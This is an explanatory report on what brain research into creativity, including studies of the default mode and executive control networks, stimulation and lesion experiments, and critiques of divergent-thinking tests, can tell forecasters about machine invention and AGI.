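# What brain science can and cannot tell us about machine invention and artificial general intelligence

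## What does it mean to ask whether the brain can inform AGI?

Some critics of confident forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) argue that because nobody knows how brains invent things, nobody can say with confidence when machines will.

AGI means, roughly, an AI system able to do nearly all the cognitive work that people can do. Some argue that building one requires understanding how the brain works. The usual reply is that engineers can build a machine for a job without knowing how a brain does it. People on both sides use "invention", "knowing how" and "AGI" in several senses, and they cite brain studies that differ a good deal in what they can show.

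Invention has been one of AI's aims from the start. The philosopher Margaret Boden (2009) recalls in *Computer Models of Creativity* that the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth Summer School, which many people treat as the birth of the field, named creativity, invention and discovery among its aims. Invention is also the ability for which learning from examples looks least sufficient. A program can learn to read handwriting from millions of cases that people have already solved, but an invention, by definition, had no solved case before it. Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company Google DeepMind, similarly reserves "true creativity" for a new concept that does more than extrapolate from what people already know, as Albergotti (2026) reports in *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for science*. Invention also matters to forecasters because a system able to invent could work on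 the next AI system.

### Creativity and invention

Psychologists mostly define creativity by two conditions: an idea must be new, and it must be useful or fit its purpose. Kim and Runco, in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, describe this definition as widely accepted, though turning it into a score has proved harder. Dean Keith Simonton (2012), in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, argues that creativity is C = O × A, where O is originality and A is adaptiveness, each measured on a scale with a true zero. Reinventing the wheel today has O = 0 and an aeroplane made of cinderblocks has A = 0, so both score zero, whereas adding the two numbers would rank both highly.

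Simonton thinks that novelty and utility are not enough to define creativity, so he adds surprise as a third factor, giving C = N × U × S. He adapts this factor from the US Patent Office, which grants a patent only for an invention that is new, useful and not obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field. He illustrates it with two explanations of the Michelson–Morley experiment, which in the 1880s failed to find the effect that physicists expected the Earth's motion to have on light. The Lorentz–FitzGerald contraction and Einstein's special relativity both explain the result with equivalent equations, so Simonton scores them equally on novelty and utility. He ranks Einstein higher once surprise is counted, because Einstein challenged or ignored premises of classical physics that the rival account kept.

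Invention is creativity that produces a working device, method, theory or proof that experts did not have before. A good pun, for example, is creative but not an invention.

Boden sorts creative ideas by how people reach them. *Combining* joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. *Exploring* means finding new ideas within the rules of an accepted style or theory, which she calls a conceptual space. An essay on her scheme in the online magazine IAI gives the example of another impressionist painting. *Transforming* changes one of the rules, which makes possible ideas that the old rules excluded. August Kekulé, for example, had to give up the assumption that every organic molecule is a string of carbon atoms to propose that benzene is a ring.

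The line between exploring and transforming is a matter of judgement. Even a trivial change of rule permits something new, so someone has to decide whether the change was fundamental. One objection is that transforming is only exploring at a higher level, among sets of rules. Boden answers that transforming alters some of the starting rules, while exploring alters none. She does not look down on exploring, since she thinks even celebrated scientists, including Crick and Watson, spent most of their time on it.

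Boden also separates an idea that is new to the person who has it from an idea that nobody has had before. *Human Creativity and AI* (Xie, 2025) discusses the case of calculus, over which Newton and Leibniz disputed priority. Whichever of them was second still had an idea that was new to him, and his brain presumably had to do much the same work. Boden concludes that a science of creativity should explain how people have ideas that are new to them, since an idea that is new to history is also new to the person who has it. She compares this to tennis, where understanding a Wimbledon champion first requires understanding how an ordinary player manages on the municipal courts. Forecasters tend to be more interested in ideas that nobody has had before, because a machine that rediscovered calculus unaided would add nothing to mathematics, however much its builders learned from it.

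### What "knowing how" could mean

Boden wrote in 2009 that AI scientists have no hope of modelling creativity on a computer unless they know how people do it. That leaves open what sort of knowledge they need. In a scheme published in 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr held that one can understand any information-processing system at three levels, and one of his illustrations was a shop's cash register. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies this scheme to both brains and language models (neural networks trained to predict text).

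The *computational* level describes what the register computes and why. It adds prices rather than multiplying them because the order in which goods reach the cashier should not change the bill, and buying nothing should cost nothing. The *algorithmic* level describes the procedure and how the machine represents numbers. A register might store prices as decimal digits and add them column by column from the right, carrying as needed, or it might convert everything to binary first. The *implementation* level is the hardware, such as cogs or transistors. Many procedures can produce the same sum, and each can run on many kinds of hardware.

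Computational knowledge of a brain that invents would be a statement of the problem that invention solves and what makes one solution better than another. A builder could turn that statement into a training target or a score for candidate ideas. A forecaster could check whether anyone trains today's systems on something like it. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, give a simpler example of success, the circuit that steers the eyes. It receives signals for eye velocity and sends out signals for eye position. Position is the integral of velocity, so theorists quickly inferred that the circuit integrates. They started from a plain fact about eyes, and the corresponding fact about invention is much less obvious.

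A builder with algorithmic knowledge would know how a brain comes up with candidate ideas, what it draws from memory, and how it decides which candidates to keep. At this level, someone could copy the brain's method without copying its cells. Bechtel and Shagrir point out that an engineer needs to know the organisation as well as the parts, since the same parts put together differently will do different things. A forecaster could compare the brain's steps with what machines already do to see which steps are missing.

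Knowledge of the brain's hardware covers its cells, connections and signals. A forecaster can use it to estimate how much computing a brain does, and so how large a computer might have to be to match it. A chip designer might borrow from it directly. But even with a complete wiring diagram, researchers would still have to work out the procedure that the hardware carries out.

Because the levels constrain one another only loosely, a person can know a lot about one and little about another. Some writers reject so clean a separation and think the details of the neurons are all the explanation anyone needs, a view Bechtel and Shagrir argue against.

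### How researchers study a working brain

Researchers who use brain scanning or electrical recording observe the brain without disturbing it, so they find correlations. Evidence of cause requires a change to the brain. Experimenters can make that change by stimulation, while lesion studies examine people whose brains have been changed by illness or injury.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. When neurons in a patch of brain become more active, more oxygenated blood flows in than they need. Haemoglobin disturbs a magnetic field less when it carries oxygen, so the scanner detects a slightly stronger signal. The signal peaks about five seconds after the activity, and each point in the image combines signals from at least hundreds of thousands of neurons. Researchers compare the signal during the task they are studying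 with the signal during a control task. They also compute functional connectivity, the degree to which activity in two regions rises and falls together. Both methods show which regions were active but not whether the person needed them for the task, because a region may only be reacting to activity elsewhere.

Electrical recording is faster. In electroencephalography (EEG), electrodes on the scalp pick up voltage changes within milliseconds, though the skull blurs them and makes their source hard to locate. Surgeons sometimes place electrodes inside the brains of people with epilepsy to find where seizures begin. With the patient's consent, researchers can then record small groups of cells, or single neurons, while the patient does a task. The surgeon chooses the sites for medical reasons, so the coverage is patchy. Knowing which region became active first rules out some causal explanations,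 but it does not prove any of those that remain.

Brain stimulation lets experimenters interfere with brain activity. In transcranial magnetic stimulation, a coil held against the head gives off brief magnetic pulses that create currents in the tissue underneath. A gentler technique passes a weak current between electrodes on the scalp, and surgeons can also stimulate the brain through implanted electrodes. If experimenters randomly assign people to real or sham stimulation, a reliable difference in performance must come from the stimulation. Tracing the effect to one region is harder, because currents spread and their effects travel along the brain's connections. A drop in performance is evidence that the tissue matters to the task, but it doesn't show what the tissue contributes.

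In a lesion study, researchers test people who have lost part of the brain to a stroke, an infection or surgery, and compare them with healthy people or with patients whose damage lies elsewhere. If only the patients with damage in one place fail a task, that place or a pathway running through it was probably necessary for the task. Hassabis, who was a neuroscientist before he founded DeepMind, published a lesion study in 2007. As Albergotti recounts, it examined patients with damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that people need to form new memories, and provided evidence on whether imagination depends on the same mechanisms as memory. Lesion evidence is causal, but it has some large caveats. Researchers don't assign the damage at random, it seldom keeps to one region, and the rest of the brain may have reorganised since.

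It also matters which of Marr's levels a method addresses. Ku and colleagues list fMRI and single-neuron recording as tools for the implementation level. For the algorithmic level they list behavioural experiments, in which psychologists infer the procedure from reaction times, error patterns and similarity judgements. A scan can show where activity occurs, but researchers cannot work out the steps of the procedure from that alone.

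Creativity is hard to study in the brain because experimenters cannot reliably prompt it, as the neuroscientist Anna Abraham explains in *The Neuroscience of Creativity*, a Scientific American interview. An experimenter can prompt a memory by asking what somebody did on their last birthday, but a person asked to be creative may not succeed. Most brain-recording methods also tolerate little movement and capture activity over short spans, while a scientific theory develops over a long and unpredictable time.

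Researchers therefore often fall back on short tests of divergent thinking, which means producing many varied ideas from one starting point instead of finding a single right answer. In a standard test, the alternate uses task (AUT), people might have two minutes to name as many unusual uses for a brick as possible. If someone offers a doorstop, a paperweight, a bookend and, ground to powder, a red pigment, their fluency score is four, the number of answers. Flexibility is the number of categories, perhaps two here, because the first three answers all use the brick as a weight. Originality depends on how rare each answer is among everyone tested, or on judges' ratings, and the pigment would score highest. An ordinary use such as building a wall earns nothing. In brain-scanning studies, the control task may be to name the object's ordinary uses. Researchers disagree about how well these tests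 measure real inventiveness.

Two brain networks come up constantly in this research. The default mode network (DMN) includes areas along the brain's midline, at the front and back, and parts of the parietal and temporal lobes. It got its name because it is active when people lie in a scanner with nothing to do. It is also active when they remember, imagine or let their thoughts drift. The executive control network (ECN), which some papers call the frontoparietal network, includes outer regions of the frontal and parietal lobes. It is active when people pursue a goal, for instance by holding an instruction in mind or suppressing an automatic response. The pair interests creativity researchers because the DMN might generate new ideas and the ECN might fit them to a purpose, though whether the networks divide the work this way is an empirical question.

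### AGI with and without invention

The phrase "nearly all the cognitive work that people can do" is loose, especially about invention. Few people invent anything in the strict sense, and those who do spend little of their time on it, so a reader could take "nearly all" to leave invention out, though another might consider invention the main requirement.

Hassabis includes invention in his definition of AGI. In January 2026 he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that AGI must have every human cognitive capability, up to the creativity of the most admired scientists and artists, as well as physical skill. Solving a conjecture would not be enough; the system would have to come up with a breakthrough conjecture, a new theory of physics, or a new genre of art. In Boden's terms this is transformation, which is harder than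 invention in general, since a new proof of an old conjecture already counts as an invention. On that definition, he thought AGI was five to ten years away. Kantrowitz also asked him about a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who called AGI under-defined and wished everybody could agree that the field had already gone past it. Hassabis flatly disagreed and said that AGI should not become a marketing term.

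According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he has also proposed testing an AI system by training it only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at something like general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Relativity is a century old, so the discovery would be new only to the machine. Withholding later knowledge keeps the machine from simply repeating the answer.

Kantrowitz objected that a system able to do all this would count as superintelligent. Hassabis replied that individual people have done such things, so the standard is still a human one. The disagreement is over which humans should set the standard. Boden recounts that the AI pioneer Seymour Papert used to warn against what he called the "superhuman human fallacy", the claim that AI has failed because it cannot match the heights of human intelligence, when most people cannot match them either. Someone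 who agrees with Papert will set the bar at what ordinary competent people do, which mostly removes invention from the definition of AGI.

The definition of AGI affects forecast dates partly as a matter of logic. Suppose two forecasters have the same expectations about AI progress, but one defines AGI as a system that does ordinary office work as well as people do, and the other adds that it must also invent. Any system that meets the second definition also meets the first, so the second forecaster's median date can be no earlier. How much later it is depends on how long they expect invention to take after the other abilities arrive. One reason people give for expecting invention to come last is that nobody knows certain things about the brain.

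## Which brain networks are at work when people think of new ideas?

At least two brain networks, the default mode network (DMN) and the executive control network (ECN), are active when people think of new ideas. People whose DMN and ECN interact in certain ways also tend to do better on creativity tests. The evidence for both claims is fairly good. There is much less evidence that people need either network to have new ideas, and most of it comes from tasks that last a minute or two, such as naming unusual uses for a brick.

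The usual hypothesis is that the default mode network (DMN) generates ideas and the executive control network (ECN) fits them to a goal. In Technology Networks' *What happens in your brain when you get creative*, Emmanuelle Volle, a neurologist at the Paris Brain Institute, calls creativity "the result of dynamic cooperation" between the two networks.

### Cooperation between the networks

It is somewhat surprising that the two networks cooperate. DMN activity usually falls when people turn to a demanding task in the outside world, and people tend to do worse at the task when that activity stays high. Early scanning studies of creativity nonetheless found activity in regions associated with imagination and in regions associated with control, and it was unclear how the two were related.

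In *Default and Executive Network Coupling Supports Creative Idea Production*, Beaty, Benedek and colleagues (2015) used fMRI to scan people during a divergent thinking task. They found a set of regions that included hubs of both the default and executive networks, and coupling between the two networks increased during the task. The set was also more efficient in people who were better at divergent thinking. Efficiency is a measure from graph theory that is high when a short chain of connections links any region to any other.

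The coupling between the default mode network and the executive control network seems to change as people work on a problem. According to a 2026 review, *Brain plasticity in response to artistic and non-artistic training*, hubs of the two networks connect differently at different stages of a divergent thinking task. Early in the task, the default mode network couples with the salience network, which may help the brain switch between the other two.

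*Dynamic switching between brain networks predicts creative ability* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of such switching. Chen and colleagues combined ten independent samples, with 2,433 people in all, from Austria, Canada, China, Japan and the United States. Everyone had an fMRI scan at rest and took a test of divergent thinking. Researchers usually average functional connectivity over a whole scan, but Chen and colleagues tracked its changes during the scan and counted how often each brain switched between the DMN and the ECN.

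The number of switches predicted divergent thinking but not general intelligence. This matters because a measure that predicted both might only reflect general ability. The researchers also found that creativity followed an inverted U. It was highest at an intermediate point on their measure of the balance between the networks and lower towards either end. They take this to mean that people are most creative when neither spontaneous thought nor control dominates.

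The participants were resting in the scanner, so the main result links high scores to differences between people's brains but provides little evidence about what a brain does while having an idea. The researchers therefore scanned another 31 people during a task. Their brains switched more often while they were thinking of creative ideas than in a control condition, and the inverted U appeared again. A sample of 31 is enough to detect a large difference between two conditions, but small for establishing the shape of a curve.

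Chen and colleagues say that switching "reliably" predicts creativity, which means that the relationship is consistent, not that it is strong. In a sample of 2,433 people, a correlation of only 0.04 would usually count as statistically significant. The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation in creativity that switching accounts for, so a correlation of 0.04 would account for less than 0.2%, while a correlation of 0.3 would account for 9%. Only a strong relationship would suggest that switching explains much of why some people are more creative than others.

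### Disrupting the default mode network

To find out whether people need the DMN for new ideas, researchers have to interfere with it. *The default network is causally linked to creative thinking* (Shofty, Gonen and colleagues, 2022) did this in 13 people who were awake during surgery to remove a brain tumour. Surgeons keep such patients awake so that they can find the language areas and avoid cutting them. They find these areas with a weak electric current, which briefly disrupts the tissue it touches. The researchers had already mapped each patient's DMN with fMRI, and during surgery they stimulated a spot inside it in nine patients and a spot outside it in the other four.

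Each patient did the alternate uses task (AUT) for five objects without stimulation, then for five different objects while the current went on and off every ten seconds. The researchers scored the originality of each use by how rare it was among the answers of 92 healthy adults. Using a shoe as a doorstop scored zero because 14% of those adults had thought of it. Putting it on one's head for balance training scored the maximum of two because only about 1% had.

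Patients named fewer uses during stimulation, but their answers were no less original. However, fluency fell no more in the DMN group than in the controls, so tiredness or a harder set of objects could explain the drop in both groups.

Shofty and colleagues suspected that they had missed some of their targets, since the brain can shift once a surgeon has opened the skull. They used the recorded position of each stimulation to work out which regions that spot was connected to, then compared those connections with a standard map of the DMN. Fluency fell only in patients whose connections at that spot closely matched the map. Every patient was given the same two sets of objects, so neither tiredness nor difficulty easily explains the difference between the groups. But the researchers only divided the patients this way after the planned comparison had found no effect, and there are many ways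 to divide 13 patients. The result is a good reason to repeat the experiment with the division fixed in advance.

Two years later, Bartoli, Devara and colleagues (2024), a team that included Shofty, got a different result in *Default mode network electrophysiological dynamics and causal role in creative thinking*. They studied 13 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes implanted in their brains. In one task, the patients looked at an object for 20 seconds and then had up to a minute to list other uses for it. In the other, they watched a coloured shape, let their minds wander, and then described their thoughts. The patients did three blocks of these tasks, and nine received stimulation in the DMN throughout the second.

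The researchers scored originality by semantic distance. A program represents each word's meaning as a list of numbers, based on the contexts in which the word occurs, and measures, on a scale from 0 to 2, how far an answer's meaning is from the object's. The median score fell from 0.97 without stimulation to 0.94 with it, and recovered in the third block. Mind-wandering scores did not change.

The drop of 0.03 is only about 3% of the usual score, and it is hard to know how much to trust it. Bartoli and colleagues report P < 0.001 and say they used a signed-rank test on paired averages from nine patients. With nine patients, that test cannot give a two-sided P value below 2 in 512, or about 0.004, so the published figure must come from some other calculation. The objects also differed between blocks but were the same for every patient. If the objects in the second block led to less original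 answers, scores would have dipped and recovered even without stimulation. Comparing these patients with others who did the same blocks unstimulated would help check this, but there were only four of those.

The researchers report in their summary that stimulation did not affect fluency. They measured fluency with their own score, called variability, which is the sum of the distances between every pair of a person's answers. Losing one answer lowers this score a lot, because four answers make six pairs and three answers make only three. The average fell from 5.04 to 4.59, a difference well within chance. But with nine patients, a modest loss of fluency could easily go undetected.

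So disrupting the DMN reduced fluency but not originality in one study, and originality but apparently not fluency in the other. Bartoli and colleagues point to differences in where and how the two teams stimulated the brain and in how they scored the answers. Shofty's team stimulated only the left hemisphere, including parietal, frontal and temporal sites. In the later study, eight of the nine sites were towards the front of the brain, most of them near the midline. Different parts of the DMN may well contribute different things. One or both results could also be flukes, since each team tested several outcomes on very few people.

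Both teams suggest that stimulation may have interfered with memory. Someone thinking of uses for a shoe has to recall what shoes are like and where they have seen them. If recall becomes harder, they may come up with fewer answers or more obvious ones, and which score drops could depend on the details of the test. If this is right, people need the DMN for new ideas because they need memory for them, and the results don't show where originality comes from. The unchanged mind-wandering scores count slightly against this explanation, since recounting one's thoughts also takes memory. However, those scores measured semantic distance from a blue square, which is an odd way to measure mind-wandering.

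Neither experiment tested whether the DMN has to work with the ECN. Bartoli and colleagues recorded similar activity in the two networks while patients looked at an object, but the activity diverged once the patients began to answer. They think the similarity may reflect cooperation, though they did not measure communication between the networks.

Luchini, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing creativity with covert neurofeedback*, tried to change the coupling itself. They measured brain activity with near-infrared light, which tracks blood oxygen much as fMRI does, and rewarded 15 people whenever activity in a hub of the DMN and a hub of the ECN rose and fell together. Another 15 people received the same training with a movement-related region in place of the ECN hub. The participants did not know what brain activity they were being trained to produce. About a day later, the people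 who had trained DMN–ECN coupling showed more of it during the AUT, and their ideas had become more original. The comparison group instead became faster on a test of responding to some signals and holding back on others.

This is the most direct evidence so far that cooperation between the two networks helps people have original ideas. The comparison group is useful because a general benefit of practice or attention should have shown up in both groups. But with only 15 people per group, the result needs a larger replication before anyone relies on it.

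### A common circuit for different kinds of creativity

Brain-scanning studies of creativity disagree a good deal about which regions are active. People tend to activate different regions when they improvise music, draw, write or list uses for a brick. Kutsche, Taylor and colleagues (2025) asked whether these regions might nonetheless belong to one circuit, in *Mapping Neuroimaging Findings of Creativity and Brain Disease Onto a Common Brain Circuit*.

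The researchers started with 36 fMRI studies of 857 people, which together reported 415 points in the brain that were more active during a creative task than during a control task. For each study, they used resting scans of 1,000 other healthy people to map where brain activity rose and fell with activity at that study's points, and where it moved in the opposite direction. They then overlaid the 36 maps to look for regions that appeared repeatedly.

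The right frontal pole, at the front of the brain, stood out. Its activity tends to fall when activity at the reported points rises, which is called negative connectivity. In 86% of the studies, the active points belonged to a circuit defined by this relationship. Randomly chosen points did not produce the same pattern, nor did points from 150 maps based on studies of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind briefly. The active points from 30 further creativity studies fell in the circuit more often than expected by chance.

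Kutsche and colleagues inferred this relationship from people lying at rest, because most fMRI studies report only the regions that become more active. They did not see the frontal pole switch off during creative work. Researchers also disagree about what negative connectivity means.

If the frontal pole holds creativity back, damage to it should harm creativity less than damage elsewhere, and might even help. Kutsche and colleagues checked this against an earlier study of 56 patients with brain lesions, led by Anna Abraham, one of their co-authors. The study grouped patients into five groups by the location of their damage. Those with damage to the side of the frontal lobe did worst on creativity tests. Those with damage to the frontal pole did best, and on one task they scored higher than healthy people, though that difference was not statistically significant.

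The published statistics make this check look stronger than it is. The researchers report P < 0.001 for the difference between groups, but the degrees of freedom show that their sample was 180 values (36 maps for each of five groups), not 56 patients. The test therefore shows that the fMRI studies agree about how the five areas of damage relate to the circuit. It doesn't show whether patients with damage in a particular part of the circuit become more or less creative, and there are only five groups to compare on that question.

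Evidence also comes from people with dementia who start to make art after they fall ill. Doctors have described this in two conditions, the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia, which changes personality and conduct, and semantic variant primary progressive aphasia, in which people lose the meanings of words. In the semantic variant, 75% of the places where brain tissue had shrunk were positively connected to the frontal pole. The pattern was roughly reversed in a third condition, which makes speech halting and effortful. Kutsche and colleagues link this condition to a loss of creativity on the basis of a single case report.

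They also compared patients with frontotemporal dementia who had become newly creative with patients who had not. The shrinkage in the first group was negatively connected to the points that are active in creative tasks (P = 0.04), while the second group showed no clear connection either way. This is suggestive, but finding a connection in only one group is weaker evidence than a direct test showing that the groups differ.

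Neurologists call a gain in one ability after damage elsewhere in the brain *paradoxical facilitation*. According to *Artistic craving in fronto-temporal dementia*, this may happen because some brain regions normally inhibit others, so damage to one region can release another from that inhibition. For example, shrinkage at the front of the brain might release visual areas towards the back. The article describes a large imaging study that identified 17 patients with visual creativity and suggested a similar explanation.

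But neurologists also recognise that these patients often make art compulsively, and the loss of social inhibition may help them do it. A person who paints all day and no longer worries what others think can produce many more paintings without becoming better at thinking of new ideas, let alone ones that are also useful.

### Having ideas and judging them

Kutsche and colleagues speculate that the frontal pole may be involved in evaluating ideas, so that when it is less active, people censor themselves less and more ideas get through. They cite earlier scanning studies in which parts of the frontal lobe were less active when people improvised or came up with ideas than when they assessed them. As of early 2025, nobody had tested the proposal by applying magnetic stimulation to the right frontal pole and measuring creativity.

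The stimulation results from the epilepsy patients fit the proposal rather badly. Going by the published coordinates, eight of the nine sites that Bartoli and colleagues stimulated were within about three centimetres of the point that Kutsche and colleagues identified, and the nearest was about two centimetres away. If disrupting that area releases creativity, stimulation might have been expected to increase originality, but originality fell. The results don't refute the proposal, because two centimetres is a large distance in the brain and stimulation can excite tissue as well as disrupt it. Kutsche and colleagues say that future work will have to reconcile their circuit with the earlier network results.

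Patients with damage to the side of the frontal lobe, which includes parts of the ECN, did worst in the lesion study, so less frontal activity is not always better. A person who could not judge ideas at all would presumably have trouble telling a good use for a brick from a silly one.

Thinking of ideas and judging them are difficult to separate in an experiment because people tend to do both together. Someone asked only to think of ideas will probably reject a few before saying anything. In the study of epilepsy patients, the researchers separated looking at the object from giving the answers, but they acknowledge that patients may have begun preparing answers during the first stage. *Neural dynamics during the generation and evaluation of creative and non-creative ideas* (November 2025) set out to compare the two activities for both creative and ordinary ideas. The paper calls the way the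 brain recruits its networks for each activity "far from understood".

### Does creativity have a place in the brain?

Arne Dietrich, a psychologist at the American University of Beirut, thinks most of this research rests on a mistake. He argued in 2024 that creativity is not one ability, so it cannot have a location, a network or a signature in the brain. A dancer, a physicist and an entrepreneur can all be creative, but they do very different things, and Dietrich sees no reason why their brains should share something extra that makes them creative. He compares the search for it to phrenology, the nineteenth-century practice of reading character from bumps on the skull. Phrenologists assigned secretiveness to one part of the brain, and although some people are secretive, nobody now expects to find the trait in a single place.

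His main complaint is about method. In a typical experiment, people do a creative task and a control task, and the researchers subtract the brain activity during the control task from the activity during the creative one. They design the control task to use the same memory, attention and perception as the creative task, so whatever remains is supposed to be creativity. But if creativity consists of memory, attention and perception working on a particular problem, the researchers have subtracted what they wanted to study.

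Dietrich notes that neuroscientists readily agree that there is no creativity centre but keep using this design. He does not think that talking about networks solves the problem, because a pattern of connections unique to creativity would still be a special ingredient. He proposes that the circuits that normally handle a kind of content also produce new combinations of it. Creative mathematics, for example, would take place in the same circuits as ordinary mathematics. He recommends that researchers study how ordinary processes contribute to different types of creative thinking, much as memory researchers stopped studying memory as a whole and divided it into kinds.

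The circuit that Kutsche and colleagues found is probably the best evidence against him, although they were not replying to him. They accept that different creative tasks activate different regions, as he would predict, but claim that the active points are connected to the same place more consistently than random points are. They got the same result when they analysed divergent thinking separately from creative tasks that involve movement. This shared connection would be hard to explain if creative tasks had nothing in common except the label.

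Dietrich could dispute this. All 36 studies compared a creative task with a non-creative one, so the circuit might reflect some other difference between the two kinds of task. For example, creative tasks in a scanner are mostly open-ended, while control tasks tend to have a correct answer. Kutsche and colleagues list the all-or-nothing split between creative and non-creative tasks among their study's limitations. They also warn that comparing creativity with working memory could hide working memory's contribution to creativity, which is close to Dietrich's own point about subtraction.

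His objection is strong against anyone who claims to have found where creativity is located in the brain, but weaker against more modest claims. Saying that people use both the DMN and the ECN when they think of uses for a brick does not imply that either network is reserved for creativity. The DMN plainly is not, since people also use it to remember and to daydream. His argument does rule out generalizing from the brick task to all creativity without further evidence. *Human brain network control of creativity*, a preprint based on recordings from inside the brain, similarly describes it as unclear how networks distinguish creative thought from other mental states.

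### What the alternate uses task measures

How far these findings apply to invention depends largely on whether the AUT and similar tests measure inventiveness. A high score might mostly show that a person is good at listing uses for things.

Semantic distance measures how far an answer is from the object, but not whether the answer is useful. "Photosynthesis" is far from "chair" and would presumably score well, though it is not a use for a chair. On Simonton's formula it should score zero. In practice, people mostly give sensible answers, and Bartoli and colleagues cite several studies in which semantic distance agrees well with human ratings of originality, though this agreement does not show that an answer would work.

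The problem with fluency is that it overlaps with ordinary verbal ability. Shofty and colleagues acknowledge this and excluded anyone whose speech the stimulation disrupted. Before stimulation, patients with a stronger connection between two hubs of the DMN tended to have higher fluency (a correlation of 0.68) but not higher originality. A person who can quickly list many uses for a button may just be good at retrieving words and memories.

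A bigger problem is that these tests may not predict who goes on to create things. Dietrich says that critics have been pointing this out for more than half a century, and he thinks the shortened versions used in scanners are worse. He also argues that the tests favour one way of being creative. Thomas Edison accumulated 1,093 patents partly by trying one option after another, and Watson and Crick methodically tested how the bases of DNA might pair. Both approaches are closer to convergent thinking, which narrows the possibilities to an answer that works. The AUT barely measures convergent thinking, so a language model's score on it is weak evidence about whether the model can invent.

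Two modest correlations can also imply only a very weak link between brain activity and invention. Suppose, for illustration, that network switching correlates at 0.2 with AUT scores, and that AUT scores correlate at 0.3 with the number of things a person invents. If switching and inventing are related only through the test scores, they will correlate at 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and switching will account for about 0.4% of the differences in how much people invent. The real correlation could be higher if switching helps inventors in ways the test doesn't measure, but researchers would have to study that directly.

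This affects some findings more than others. The result from Chen and colleagues is about divergent thinking, so it is a finding about creativity only if tests of divergent thinking measure creativity. The same goes for both stimulation studies and the neurofeedback experiment, which all used the AUT. The circuit from Kutsche and colleagues depends less on these tests, because their 36 studies also included music, drawing and writing. But these were still short tasks that a person can do while lying in a scanner, and the researchers accept that much creative behaviour cannot be studied there.

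One way around the problem is to skip the test and try to predict what people do outside the laboratory. *Predicting creative behavior using resting-state electroencephalography* describes a model trained to predict people's real-life creativity from the connections between brain regions, using electrical activity recorded from their scalps at rest. The model also worked on a separate set of recordings, so it had not merely memorised the first group. This suggests that the link between brain networks and creativity is not just a product of the AUT. But the model only helps to identify who is more creative, which it can do without explaining how those people come up with their ideas.

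## Does anyone know the steps by which a brain produces a new idea?

No one yet knows the steps. Researchers have at least five accounts of how brains produce new ideas, each with some evidence. None is yet a mechanism, meaning a description of parts and steps detailed enough to predict or rebuild what a system does. Every account includes a step such as "recombine", "restructure" or "select", and nobody can say how the brain performs it.

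*Metacontrol of human creativity* (Zhang, Sjoerds and Hommel, 2020) summarises the four stages that Graham Wallas proposed in 1926. A person investigates a problem (preparation), stops thinking about it consciously (incubation), sees a possible solution (illumination) and checks it (verification). These stages give the order of events but don't explain how the solution arises between incubation and illumination.

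A small puzzle, of a kind psychologists call a remote associates problem, makes the accounts easier to compare. Which word goes with *cream*, *skate* and *water*? The answer is *ice*. This is about as simple as a creative problem can be, so an account that can't give the steps by which someone reaches *ice* probably can't give the steps that led Kekulé to the benzene ring.

### Searching a network of meanings

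The psychologist Sarnoff Mednick, who devised these puzzles in the 1960s, thought creativity depends on how a person's memory connects concepts. In some people, *cream* brings *coffee* strongly to mind and hardly anything else. In others, it brings up several words with more even strength. Mednick called this second pattern a flatter hierarchy of associations and expected people with it to reach remote ideas more easily.

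An example with invented numbers shows how this could solve the puzzle. Suppose *cream* activates *coffee* at 0.6, *skate* activates *board* at 0.6, and *water* activates *drink* at 0.6, while all three activate *ice* at 0.3. *Ice* is not the strongest association of any of the three words, but its total is 0.9, compared with 0.6 for each of the others. In a steeper memory, where the strongest associations get 0.8 and *ice* gets 0.1 from each word, *ice* totals only 0.3, which is less than the 0.8 for each of the others.

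In *Switching, fast and slow*, Ovando-Tellez, Vigreux and colleagues (2025) timed people as they searched their memories. They gave 86 French speakers words with several meanings, such as *glace* (ice, ice cream or mirror), and asked for as many associations as possible in a minute. An answer counted as clustering if it kept to the same meaning as the previous answer, and as switching if it moved to another.

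The researchers compared the timing of the answers with the marginal value theorem, a rule from the study of foraging animals. Under this rule, an animal eating berries should leave a bush once its yield drops to the average for the whole area. By analogy, a person should leave a meaning once answers start taking longer than that person's average, and people mostly did. The average gap between answers was 3.6 seconds, with about 2.9 seconds for clustering and 4.9 for switching.

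But about 35% of answers broke the rule. People who often switched meanings before they needed to tended to do better on three-word puzzles like the one about *ice*. Those who often stuck with a meaning after answers had started coming slowly tended to list more uses, and rarer ones, in the alternate uses task (AUT). Both relationships appeared again in a second sample of 92 people. So the way of searching that produces the most answers may differ from the way that produces the most creative ones.

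The evidence from the brain is weaker. Ovando-Tellez and colleagues could predict both habits from functional connectivity, but the predictions correlated with people's behaviour at only 0.33, which accounts for about 11% of the variation. They estimated the effect of connectivity on puzzle scores through fast switching at 0.371 × 0.247 = 0.092, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. Even that is probably too high, because they chose those connections based on their correlation with fast switching in the same people. The brain pattern for slow clustering had no significant overall relationship with AUT scores.

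A flat network is not enough to solve the puzzle, because something also has to stop *coffee* from being chosen. *Divergent and convergent creativity relate to different aspects of semantic control* (Krieger-Redwood, Lanzoni and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 115 people. In one task, they had to match *salt* with something of the same colour, which meant choosing *dove* and ignoring *pepper*. People who did this well also tended to do well on three-word puzzles. People who were good at naming unusual uses for objects tended instead to be efficient at finding weak associations, such as the one between a dog and a ball. The paper attributes both skills to "semantic control", which depends partly on the left frontal lobe. But *coffee* is a distraction only if the answer is something else, and the paper's account does not explain how the brain could tell that in advance.

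Researchers also disagree about which style of search suits which task. Zhang and colleagues argued that flexible thinking helps with open-ended tasks like the AUT and that persistence helps with problems that have a single answer. Ovando-Tellez and colleagues found something close to the reverse. One possible defence of the earlier view is that people sometimes solve three-word puzzles in a flash of insight, which flexibility should help, but fast switching did not correlate with how often people reported such flashes. A theory based only on "flexibility" and "persistence" is compatible with many results like these because it does not specify particular steps.

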